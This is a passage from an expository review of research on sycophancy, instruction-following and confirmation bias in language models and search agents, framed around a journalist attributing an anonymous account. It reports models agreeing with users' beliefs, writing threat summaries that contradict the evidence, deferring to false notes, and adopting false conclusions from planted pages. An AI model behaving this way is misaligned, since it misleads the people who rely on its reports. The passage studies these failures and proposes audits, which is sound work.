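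A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Let *q* be the share of raters who choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one. In the standard mathematical treatment, training raises the reward while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. If that process reached its optimum, it would change the odds of agreement as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{disagree})} = \frac{P_0(\text{agree})}{P_0(\text{disagree})} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

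Here $P_0$ stands for the model's probabilities before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If 55% of raters prefer agreement and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 88% of the time. Real training doesn't reach the optimum exactly. Raters also reward accuracy, which lowers those odds when the user is wrong and the rater knows it.

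Training a model to be pleasant can have a similar effect. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, found that models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes and more often endorsed users' false beliefs. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Germani and Spitale (2026) write in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that human raters had rewarded cheerful, supportive answers and the reward model had learned to do the same. They prefer the word "complacency" to "sycophancy" because a model has no motive for flattery. They attribute the tendency to how companies train their models, so it can differ between models and between versions of one model.

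Instruction-following is a separate cause, because developers train assistants to do what users ask, and a user who writes "confirm that it is the agency" has asked for a confirmation. An assistant can comply without seeking her approval, and if it is only following instructions, it would attack her theory just as readily if she asked. Sycophancy would make it lean towards her theory even when she hadn't asked for support.

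### Stating a belief versus giving an instruction

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, measured these two tendencies separately. They wrote a statement of belief and its opposite for each of ten topics, which ranged from abortion and the French Revolution to whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.

In half of the prompts, the user stated a belief and then asked whether it, or its opposite, was true. In the other half, the user also told the model to focus on reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged the belief. Every prompt required a yes or no answer with a brief explanation. The researchers put all 160 prompts to six models, ten times each.

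The prompts came in pairs in which the user stated opposite beliefs. A model that ignores the user's belief will agree with it in only one prompt of each pair, so a score of 50% means the belief had no influence. The 50% baseline also applies to instructions to support or challenge a belief.

| Model | Followed the instruction | Agreed with the stated belief | Contradicted the stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
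| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% | 48.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% | 42.1% |

Scores above 50% understate an instruction's effect, because even a model that always obeyed would get half its score from cases where it would have agreed anyway. If no model ever moved against an instruction, Gemini's 83.6% means it changed its answer to suit the user in roughly two-thirds of the pairs, while Claude did so in fewer than one in five. When the user stated a belief but gave no instruction, Qwen was the most affected model, changing its answer in about 13% of pairs.

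Adas and colleagues' statistical tests show a clear effect of stated belief only for Qwen and GPT-5 Nano, although their discussion names Claude instead of Qwen. The tests probably understate the effect for Gemini, which declined to answer yes or no in 7.6% of these prompts, because they count those replies as failures to agree. Among Gemini's definite answers, 54% agreed with the user, close to GPT-5 Nano's 56%. Still, stating a belief had a much smaller effect than giving an instruction.

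Instructions also changed the models' answers about settled facts. Across the six models, 75% of answers about the triangle followed the instruction, which implies that the models changed their answer in about half of the pairs. Some defended their "no" by citing geometry on curved surfaces, where the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. An assistant could easily do the same in an investigation, selecting a correct fact because it fits the requested answer. Giving three of the models a higher reasoning setting made no consistent difference.

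Obedience was highest, at 84%, on whether the French Revolution had harmed society, and lowest, at about 63%, on DNA, climate change and LGBT rights, where the models probably had a firm default answer. The question of who runs an anonymous account has no well-known answer, so obedience on it may be closer to the level for the French Revolution than to the level for DNA. Nobody has tested this directly, and none of the prompts included documents to examine.

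A model that has just been told to focus on supporting evidence may treat the yes-or-no question as part of the same assignment, as a debater would. The high scores may therefore mix one-sided drafting with real changes of verdict. But a journalist who reads a bare "yes" can't tell which of the two she got either.

### Eight models and a fictional group

*Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, a 2026 conference paper by South African researchers Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues, describes a test much closer to an actual investigation. The researchers invented a group called the CtrlZ Society and gave it an online footprint: social media posts, a Reddit thread, a blog post, a Telegram broadcast, a code repository, a document on a text-sharing site, a domain registration record and a news article. They gave this material to eight models: GPT, Claude 3, Gemini, Meta's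 model, DeepSeek, Qwen 2.5, Mistral Large and Grok. They instructed each model to separate verified facts from inferences, state its uncertainty, avoid speculation and link every claim to a source.

Baloyi and colleagues first asked the models for a complete investigation, without naming a suspicion. Many of the models still went beyond the evidence. They inferred that the group might be in Iceland because it had registered its domain through Njalla, which the researchers describe as a registrar based there. But a registrar's location is weak evidence of where its customers live, especially if they chose it for privacy. When the researchers asked about possible mistakes, every model acknowledged that the inference might be wrong.

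Eight further prompts followed, three of which bear on suspicion:

- The researchers asked whether the group had links to foreign intelligence services or state-sponsored actors. All eight models answered that there was no evidence of any.
- They told the models that several analysts considered the group an emerging extremist organisation, and asked for confirmation. According to their text, all eight rejected the description and gave reasons.
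- They asked for a short intelligence-style summary asserting that the group was a credible and imminent threat. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemini wrote one, despite earlier analyses that had found no threat.

Meta's model described the group as "an emerging, technologically proficient, and ideologically driven entity" and the danger as growing, the opposite of what the material showed. It had received the top rating for awareness of its own errors, for tracing claims to evidence and for the investigation as a whole, so skill in analysing the material evidently didn't prevent the mistake.

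The paper isn't consistent about how many models failed. Its text says "most" models refused to write the threat summary, yet lists four of the eight as complying. In the results table, Baloyi and colleagues mark Grok as complying too, which would make five and leave only Claude 3, GPT and Qwen 2.5 refusing. The table also rates Mistral "partially" for confirmation bias, although the text says every model rejected the extremist label. A reader can't resolve either conflict without the models' original answers.

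Still, the second and third requests produced very different results under any count. At most one model wavered when the researchers asked it to confirm, while at least four complied when asked for a threat summary. This agrees with the results of Adas and colleagues, who used other models and quite different questions.

It is harder to judge how far the reassuring half of the result extends. The study used a single synthetic case and coarse ratings such as high, medium and low. Some of the models were old by 2026, such as Claude 3, which dates from 2024. The researchers don't report repeating each prompt. Even if all eight models did reject the extremist label, and we treat them as independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%.

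The test was also fairly easy in some respects. The models had just analysed the documents under strict instructions, so they could stick to a conclusion they had already reached. The suspicion came from unnamed analysts, not from the user. And because the group was harmless, a model that rejected every accusation would have scored perfectly.

These conditions may explain why Gemini confirmed a false location for the Kyiv photo when WITNESS staff asked it to. It had no documents that contradicted them. If that explanation is right, asking an assistant to "confirm" something is most dangerous when it has little evidence, as is often the case at the start of an investigation.

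### Bias without a suspicious user

Leaving the suspect's name out of the prompt doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had ChatGPT write more than 140,000 legal memos about 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences, all from cases that had ended in an arrest. They varied the suspect's name and race to test for racial bias and found no significant difference, but the memos leaned towards prosecution in nearly every condition.

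In some prompts the user was a prosecutor who needed a recommendation, and in others a defence lawyer. Each role had a short and a detailed version. The model gave a score with each memo, which the researchers put on a scale where anything above 50 pointed to prosecution. With a detailed defence prompt and an unaltered police report, the average was about 74. The prosecutor's version added fewer than 7 points, so the user's role mattered much less than the model's default lean towards prosecution.

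The researchers also planted a legal flaw in a copy of each report. In the detailed defence version, minor and moderate flaws, such as small inconsistencies or evidence of doubtful reliability, lowered the score by only 4 to 6 points. Severe flaws, such as an unconstitutional stop or a fact that ruled out the offence, lowered it by 35 points and brought the average below 50. With the short prompts, the average stayed on the prosecution side even when the flaw was severe. In one drug case, a memo predicted that the prosecution would go ahead, although the same memo stated that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

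Pulvino and colleagues conclude that the model favours prosecution even when prompted from the defence side, but their prompts don't fully support that claim. The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, not whether the client deserved prosecution, and a lawyer whose client faces a harsh prosecutor would want a high score if it was accurate. No practising prosecutors scored the same reports, so nobody knows how many of the recommendations on unaltered reports were too severe. The better evidence of a tilt towards prosecution is that the flaws mattered so little in the short prompts.

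The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, so the size of the effect may be a poor guide to current assistants, but the same mechanism could easily affect them too. The people who made the arrest write the police report, and Pulvino and colleagues suspect that the model's training data also contained far more text from prosecutions than from cases prosecutors dropped. Something similar could happen with Harbour Notes. Articles about foreign influence operations are common, while hardly anyone writes about an anonymous account that turned out to belong to a retired teacher. If the journalist also pastes in a folder of reports on the agency's past operations, the documents will suggest a suspect even though her question doesn't.

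Default tilt and sycophancy therefore need separate measurements. If an assistant blames an innocent agency 40% of the time when the user names no suspect and 45% of the time when she does, her suspicion accounts for only 5 percentage points. Making the model less sycophantic would remove those 5 points but not the other 40.

### What developers report and what they aim for

Developers now publish some results on sycophancy. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, meaning replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

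That side effect matters to investigators because an assistant that disputes every suspicion is no more informative than one that endorses them all. Journalists also can't use a general sycophancy score to predict how often a model will defer to them on an attribution, where the evidence is usually weak and there is no confirmed answer to check against.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Honesty can conflict with faithfulness to human intent when a user wants a confident accusation but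 the evidence is weak.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on this kind of conflict. According to the passage, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" falls short, but one that privately decides what the user "really" wants undermines her control. The model should also consider how she might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and raise these where appropriate. For Harbour Notes, this seems to favour an assistant that writes the case as requested and adds that a local sympathiser would leave most of the same traces. That would be more useful to the user than a refusal or silent compliance. But the Model Spec describes how models should behave, and only tests can show how often they do.

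### When obedience is not sycophancy

One could object that the most alarming results above have nothing to do with sycophancy. Lawyers write one-sided briefs and debaters argue for positions they don't hold, and we don't call that flattery. A user who asks for the case against the agency may want to see how strong it is or prepare to rebut it, so an assistant that refused to write it would be less useful.

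The objection is largely right. Li and colleagues propose that a response is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue about what she believes or prefers, the model shifts towards that cue, and the shift damages the model's grounding in evidence, for instance by hiding uncertainty or leaving out relevant alternatives. A drafting request need not reveal any belief. If the assistant writes an accurate draft and labels it as one side of the argument, the third condition is not met either. By this test, much of the obedience that Adas and colleagues measured may not be sycophancy.

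The threat summaries about the CtrlZ Society are harder to excuse than a debate speech, because readers expect the writer of an intelligence summary to have weighed the evidence. The models asserted a threat even though the documents they had seen showed none. The summaries were clearly inaccurate, but it is less clear that there was a cue, since the researchers gave an order without expressing a belief. Whether this is called sycophancy or excessive obedience, the summaries would mislead their readers.

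An investigator needs to distinguish sycophancy from instruction-following mainly because the remedies differ. If her assistant is sycophantic, she can withhold her suspicion or switch to a model with a better record. Neither will help if she gives it a drafting instruction that contains the suspicion. A less sycophantic model may follow that instruction just as faithfully, so she has to change what she asks for.

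There is also a risk to whoever reads the draft later. The journalist knows that she asked for one side. Her editor, who sees three fluent pages on the agency's guilt, may take them for the result of an inquiry, because the instruction doesn't travel with the text. A week later the journalist may half forget it herself. (How agreeable answers affect the people who read them is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

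An investigator can easily move from checking to drafting without noticing. The request "Summarise the evidence that links Harbour Notes to the agency" calls for supporting evidence only, much like the instructions in the study by Adas and colleagues, yet it sounds like research and would be a reasonable thing to type. With a search agent, such an instruction can also affect which documents the assistant finds.

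The journalist can easily check for this problem by borrowing that study's mirrored design. She could send the same request in a fresh conversation but name a different suspect, such as a local peace activist. If the assistant summarizes the evidence against the activist just as confidently, its confidence about the agency came from her wording.

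## Letting an AI agent search for the evidence

In the experiments described so far, the models either had no documents or received them from the researchers. A search agent has to find its own, so the journalist's suspicion can affect which evidence it finds as well as how it answers. Adas and colleagues found that merely stating a belief had little effect on models that answered without searching. In an experiment with search agents, a similar sentence lowered the accuracy of two models by more than 40 percentage points and had no detectable effect on three others.

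### The agent's loop

A deep research agent needs only three tools, according to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026). One searches the web and returns titles, addresses and snippets. Another fetches the full text of a page, and the last ends the search. The agent then writes its report from the pages it has collected.

Suppose the journalist tells such an agent that she believes the neighbour's intelligence agency runs Harbour Notes, and asks it to check. Her suspicion could enter at four points:

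- The agent might put the agency's name in its queries, which would bring up pages that mention the agency.
- The search engine might rank a popular accusation above a dull local news item.
- The agent might leave the local item unopened because its title has nothing to do with spies.
- After reading two articles that call the account a foreign operation, the agent might stop.

Each step also affects the next. An article about the agency supplies names of officers and front companies, which the agent can then search for.

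An agent that never finds the key evidence can rarely reason its way to the right answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six agents on the same 830 questions. On 366 of them, some agents retrieved the key evidence and others did not. Those that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest.

### How people word a search

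People also choose search terms that reflect what they already believe, as Leung and Urminsky (2025) found in 21 studies with 9,906 participants (*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*). The search engine then returns results that match those terms, so people change their minds less than they would after seeing a broader set of results.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and bitcoin, and wrote search terms to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms were slanted in one direction. The slant correlated with the person's beliefs on every topic, but only weakly (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed,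 so most of the slant seems to have been unintentional.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned search terms to test whether the wording itself matters. Some participants searched for "Nuclear energy is good" and others for "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the first group had a more favorable opinion of nuclear energy than the second. Assigned wording had the same effect on five other topics.

Letting people run another search of their own didn't weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs, though that test had only 130 participants. But when a custom search engine secretly replaced the results for people's own queries with a balanced set, their average beliefs shifted, and they rated the results as just as useful and relevant. A chatbot that gave balanced answers had a similar effect.

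The effect is modest for a single search. In the study that followed people from belief to query to later belief, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards, of which only 0.045 points came through the wording of the query. Leung and Urminsky also expect little effect where information is so scarce that every query returns the same pages, or where people hold strong views. Harbour Notes may be obscure enough that all searches for the account alone return the same pages, but adding the agency's name would bring up a large literature on foreign influence.

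Searching online can entrench a mistake or correct it. In one study in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news became 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe it. But in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, searching reduced false beliefs on average, even among people who leaned towards the falsehood and whom the researchers had told to confirm it. What people find probably depends on what is online about the topic.

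An agent that writes its own queries could in principle correct a slanted request. Leung and Urminsky saw a GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing turn "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it didn't do this consistently, and the narrow search effect reappeared when people used it to look up caffeine.

### An experiment with planted suspects

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how a suspicion affects a search agent. Xiao and Yu, both researchers at Amazon, generated 1,000 "worlds", each with 19 to 29 short documents about invented people and events. Because everything was fictional, the models couldn't answer from memory, and the researchers knew which documents were right.

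They used 200 of these worlds to test planted hypotheses. In one, the question was who had written the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three documents from the time supported the true author, three later ones named somebody else, and the rest were irrelevant. The agent could search by keyword, which returned the titles and snippets of up to three documents, or open one document in full. It could use these two tools at most eight times in total before answering.

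In one condition, each agent received only the question. In another, the user added "I believe the answer is X, but I'm not sure", where X was the wrong author, and asked the agent to check.

In the table, counter-evidence means a document that supports the true author. The arrows run from the condition with no suspect to the condition with the wrong suspect.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Runs that found counter-evidence | Runs that opened it | Chose the wrong author after opening it |
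|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
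| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

Xiao and Yu also tested a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, but left it out of this comparison because it returned many empty replies, more in one condition than in the other. Among the six models that lost accuracy, nearly all of the loss came from extra wrong answers. Very little came from agents declining to choose between the two authors, a much safer mistake in an attribution.

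### Three ways to lose the counter-evidence

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. When the user named no suspect, about 15% of their queries contained the wrong author's name. When the user mentioned that name, it appeared in 79% of Luna's queries and 68% of Sol's, and most of their searches returned more documents for the wrong author than for the right one. Sol never chose the wrong author in the 66 runs where it still opened a document for the right one, but its queries usually failed to retrieve that evidence, much like those of the people Leung and Urminsky studied.

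The search tool makes this failure hard to interpret. It ranked documents by the words they shared with the query, so including the suspect's name favoured documents that named the suspect. Xiao and Yu therefore can't tell whether the models were looking for support or just repeating the user's words. The same query might do less harm in a search engine that matches meaning, which could return an article rebutting the accusation. Naming the suspect also isn't harmful in itself. Opus 5 put the name in 29% of its queries, up from 16%, and found the counter-evidence as often as before, presumably because its other queries left the name out.

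Agents searching the real web also differ in whether a user's cue changes their queries. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet, sometimes asking them to pay special attention to growth or to resilience. The request detectably changed the search wording of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5, but not that of one built on an OpenAI model. This is roughly the opposite of Xiao and Yu's pattern, so an agent's developer is a poor guide to whether a cue will affect its searches. The comparison is loose, though, because stating a priority is different from voicing a suspicion, and each agent ran each prompt only six times.

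Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence but didn't open it. When its search results included a document for the true author, it opened one in 77% of runs without a suspect and in 39% of runs with the wrong suspect. In an investigation, the agent might find a local newspaper's profile of the Harbour Notes author in its search results but read another article about spies instead.

Some people also open pages selectively. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, participants primed with a negative belief about a health topic viewed fewer pages that contradicted it than a neutral group did, but only if they scored low on a test of online health literacy. High scorers primed with the same belief viewed more of these pages. This suggests that skill can reverse the habit, at least in people.

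An agent may also rely on search results without opening any pages. The Claude agent that Sharma and Suchdev tested had a tool for fetching pages but wrote all 18 of its reports this way. Such an agent can easily miss a finding that appears only in the body of a long page, no matter whom the journalist suspects.

MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found and opened the counter-evidence about as often as before, with a modest drop for MiniMax. However, they chose the suspect more often anyway. GLM-5 did so in 25% of the runs in which it had opened a document for the true author, up from 1%. MiniMax's rate was 45%, but it was already 23% in runs without any suspect, so about half of its failures reflect a general weakness in weighing conflicting documents. Xiao and Yu also assigned models to this group by elimination, so the three may not share one cause.

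Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found a similar failure in agents that can use tools to check other agents' work. A false note attributed to an authority led these judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, although they had collected decisive evidence. In one pattern, which Brown and colleagues call "overtrust", the judge checked the result, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

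Reading more counter-evidence therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer, which limits what corrective prompts can achieve. The journalist would also need a different check for each of the three failures. She could spot narrow queries in the agent's search log and unopened pages in its result lists. To find out whether the agent had read the right page but rejected its evidence, she would have to read the page herself.

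### When the suspicion is right

Investigators often suspect the right person, and a correct suspicion helps the agent. When the user named the true author, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and the gain was statistically clear for seven of the nine models. The name served as a search term that led to the right documents.

For Luna, which gained the most, it is possible to work out when naming a suspect pays off. If the user is right with probability *p*, naming the suspect improves the agent's expected accuracy only if

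$$30.5\,p > 43.5\,(1-p)$$

which means that *p* must be above 59%. With the 10% probability that the journalist first gave to the agency, naming it would cost about 36 points on average.

Even when naming a suspect raises accuracy, it makes the agent's agreement less informative. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Luna must have been right in at most 69.5% of runs without a suspect, and therefore in at most 26% of runs with the wrong one. If nearly all of its wrong answers in the other 74% or more named the suspect, Luna was at most 1.35 times as likely to agree with a correct suspicion as with a wrong one. Its agreement would then raise the probability that a suspicion is correct from 10% to only 13%. A journalist who hears "yes, it is the agency" after an apparently independent search would probably assume she had learned much more.

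It is less clear why the models followed the user. Xiao and Yu also asked them to state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's improvement was statistically clear. The models may defer to users more than they cling to their own first ideas, but this isn't a fair comparison. The people were invented, so a model could only guess blindly, and its guess usually wouldn't match the name that the misleading documents supported. Xiao and Yu say the effect of the user's suspicion could come from confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy.

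### The order of results and the pull of earlier work

Search results can also introduce a slant when the user names nobody. In another set of worlds, Xiao and Yu made the first page of results always show the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant. They changed only which of the two relevant documents came first. The agent could make three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

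Putting the wrong document first raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine models. These included the Claude models that had not been swayed by a wrong suspicion, with increases of 16.5 points for Sonnet 4.6, 15 for Sonnet 5 and 26 for Opus 5. Opus 5 opened the right document, which came second, in 58 runs and never gave the wrong answer in those runs. In the other 142 runs, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time.

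When the researchers instead put the full text of all the relevant documents in the prompt, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The order seems to matter mainly because it influences what an agent reads. But the two conditions also differ in other ways. For example, an agent that is given all the documents doesn't have to ration its tool calls.

In real investigations, popular claims may well rank high in search results. Posts accusing the Brown University student drew hundreds of thousands of views, while the correction was one remark at a news conference. An agent that searched neutrally for the gunman's identity could have found the accusation first.

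But a page's rank may matter less when an agent reads more pages. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted misleading pages among the search results of deep research agents. A single page raised the share of reports that adopted a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Placing such pages at the front of the results (66.2%) rather than the back (64.5%) made almost no difference. Their agents received ten results per query and ran long investigations, whereas Xiao and Yu's could open at most two documents. Result order is probably most dangerous when a journalist asks for a quick answer.

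Past work can also keep an agent on an unproductive line of search. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier steps that followed a dead end, then measured how often they switched to a productive line. Qwen3-Next always switched when it had no history, 87% of the time after an equally long neutral history, and only 23.5% of the time after the dead end. Compared with the neutral history, the dead end reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven other models and made no difference in MiniMax. Telling the agent that somebody else had done the earlier work didn't detectably help. If the journalist has spent an afternoon searching for links to the agency, she may therefore do better to start a new session without her notes than to ask the agent to continue.

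All of these results come from an artificial setting. The typical document was 17 or 18 words long, and the nine-word snippets often revealed its answer. Real web pages are long and ambiguous, and few state outright who runs an anonymous account. One candidate was always the right answer, so an agent never had to conclude that the evidence was insufficient. Commercial agents also make many more searches, which gives them more chances to find counter-evidence but also to build on an early mistake. The experiment is good evidence that a suspicion can divert a search at several points, but it can't show how often this happens in newsrooms.

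### Deciding to stop

An agent that reads every page fairly can still produce a slanted result if it stops searching when the evidence happens to favor a theory. Suppose half of the relevant pages support the agency theory and the agent picks pages at random. If it always reads five, supporting pages will be in the majority half the time. If it instead stops as soon as supporting pages outnumber the others, and gives up after five, they will be in the majority 69% of the time.

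Brown and colleagues observed something close to this rule. Besides overtrust, they describe "under-investigation", in which the judge stops investigating at the first sign that supports the false note.

An agent may also stop searching because an answer is easy to accept. *DRNoise* (2026) tests this with tasks in which no document states the right answer, but two separate chains of records lead to it. The researchers then add an ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer. The agents did not consistently gather and use the records when this document was available.

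Attribution often has the same structure. The evidence of who runs Harbour Notes may lie in posting times, registration records and old complaints about a bus route, none of which names anybody. A blogger's flat statement that the agency runs the account would look like a complete answer, and the journalist, who already suspects the agency, would be likely to see it as confirmation.

### One-sided reports from commercial products

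Controlled experiments can plant a suspect, but most investigators use commercial products whose inner workings they can't adjust. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited such products from the outside, using answers collected by 27 August 2025. The audit used 303 questions, 168 of them about public debates, such as whether to ban bottled water. An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side.

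By this measure, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 63.1% from Perplexity and YouChat, 80.1% from Gemini and 94.8% from Microsoft's Copilot. The test was lenient in that a single opposing sentence was enough to pass.

The audit was harsh in another respect, because its debate questions were slanted. One was why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. With a question like that, a one-sided reply may just be what the user asked for, as with a request to "write the case". GPT-5's deep research mode produced one-sided reports both when asked why bottled water should be banned and when asked why it should not. The audit shows that these products tended to accept the user's framing, but it doesn't show how they would treat a neutral question.

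Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also checked whether cited sources supported the statements attached to them. Citation accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80% across systems. The lower end is uncertain because the figure for Gemini's deep research mode is 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the results table. A language model made these judgements, which correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62).

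The products have changed a great deal since August 2025, so the percentages no longer describe what an investigator would get. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 test included Gemini's deep research product, which also adopted false conclusions from planted pages. In Sharma and Suchdev's test, 21 of the 24 reports written with a stated priority focused on that priority, and no agent asked what the user meant by it. Newer agents therefore still seem to follow the user's framing, but neither study counts one-sided answers, so it is unknown whether these have become more or less common.

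### Comparing what the agent read with what it could have read

A citation check compares each statement with the page it cites, so it can't reveal pages that the agent never found or opened.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes an audit that starts from the available evidence instead of the finished report. The audit fixes a pool of candidate documents in advance and scores each one between −1, if it opposes a claim, and +1, if it supports the claim. The average score over the whole pool shows which way the available evidence leans, and the average over the documents the agent opened shows which way the evidence behind its report leans. The gap between the two averages measures how slanted the agent's selection was.

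Suppose 20 documents bear on Harbour Notes, and 8 point to the agency while 12 point away from it, giving an average of −0.2. If the agent opens five, four of which point to the agency, the average of what it read is +0.6. It could summarise and cite all five correctly and still reach a conclusion opposite to the balance of the evidence.

Scoring every document can be expensive, so Xiao and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the pool average from a single search, which they call Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). A model first predicts the score of each of the *N* documents in the pool from features known before the search. The method then corrects the average prediction, $\bar m$, using the documents that the agent opened:

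$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

Here *K* is the maximum number of steps and *T* is the number the agent took. $Y_t$ is the true score of the document opened at step *t*, and $m_t$ is its predicted score. $p_t$ is the probability that the agent would pick that document, and $s_t$ is the probability that it would still be searching at that step. If the agent was four times as likely as a random draw to pick a document, the correction counts that document a quarter as much. Because a few unusual documents can greatly change the result of a short search, CESS then moves the estimate partway back towards the prediction.

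Xiao and colleagues tried this on a public deep research agent with 36 debate topics. They ran each topic three times with supporting documents ranked high and three times with opposing ones ranked high. After two documents, the average of what the agent had read differed from the pool average by 0.57 and pointed in the wrong direction in 49% of runs. CESS reduced the error to 0.23 and the share of runs with the wrong direction to 31%.

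Most of that improvement came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 without any correction for the agent's choices. In a longer test on the same kind of topics, a simple blend of what the agent had read and the average from earlier questions was more accurate than CESS. These results support comparing an agent's reading with a pool more strongly than they support this particular formula, and no formula is necessary when the pool is small enough to score in full.

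The audit can't show which stage of the search caused the slant. To find out, Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 searches in which the agent either chose the documents or was given random ones, and either decided when to stop or stopped at a fixed limit. On a given question, the effect of the agent's document choices was fairly consistent from run to run (repeatability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect), but the effect of its stopping decisions was not (about 0.10). An auditor could therefore learn something about an agent's document choices from a few runs, but very little about its stopping decisions.

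The method also depends on the pool of documents. Even if the pool average points towards the agency, the agency may not be guilty. If all documents have equal weight, ten articles that copy one blog post count ten times, although an auditor could make them share a single weight. If the agent had no chance of reaching some documents, the method gives a range instead of a single number. With a quarter of the pool out of reach, that range is 0.5 points wide on the two-point scale. CESS also needs the probability of every choice the agent made, which users of commercial products normally can't see.

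The journalist could still make a rough version of the comparison by hand. She could run the agent three times, once naming the agency, once naming the local activist and once naming nobody, then combine the pages that any run returned. If the run that named the agency opened nine of the ten pages that support her theory but only one of the eight that count against it, she would know the search was slanted, even if every citation was correct. She would still miss any page that none of the three runs returned.

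## How a one-sided set of evidence raises an investigator's confidence

A slanted search does harm only if somebody believes the result. Even if every page the agent finds is genuine and a careful journalist weighs each one properly, the search can still mislead her if she doesn't know which pages are missing.

### Ten clues, four of them shown

Suppose ten independent clues bear on who runs Harbour Notes. Four favour the agency, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The other six count against it, each with a ratio of 1/2. The journalist starts from even odds. If she sees all ten clues, her odds become

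$$1 \times 2^4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

which is a probability of 20%. If the assistant shows her only the four favourable clues, her odds become $2^4 = 16$, or 94%.

The investigator's only mistake is treating the four clues as a fair sample of the evidence. All four are true, her arithmetic is correct, and she could make this mistake without wanting the agency to be guilty.

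If she knows the assistant picked them because they were favourable, the right answer depends on how many clues it had to choose from. Suppose each clue has a two-in-three chance of favouring the agency if the agency runs the account, and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't, which gives the ratios above. An assistant with ten clues could find at least four favourable ones 98% of the time if the agency runs the account and 44% of the time if it doesn't, so finding four has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2. With 50 clues, the assistant could almost always find four, whoever runs the account.

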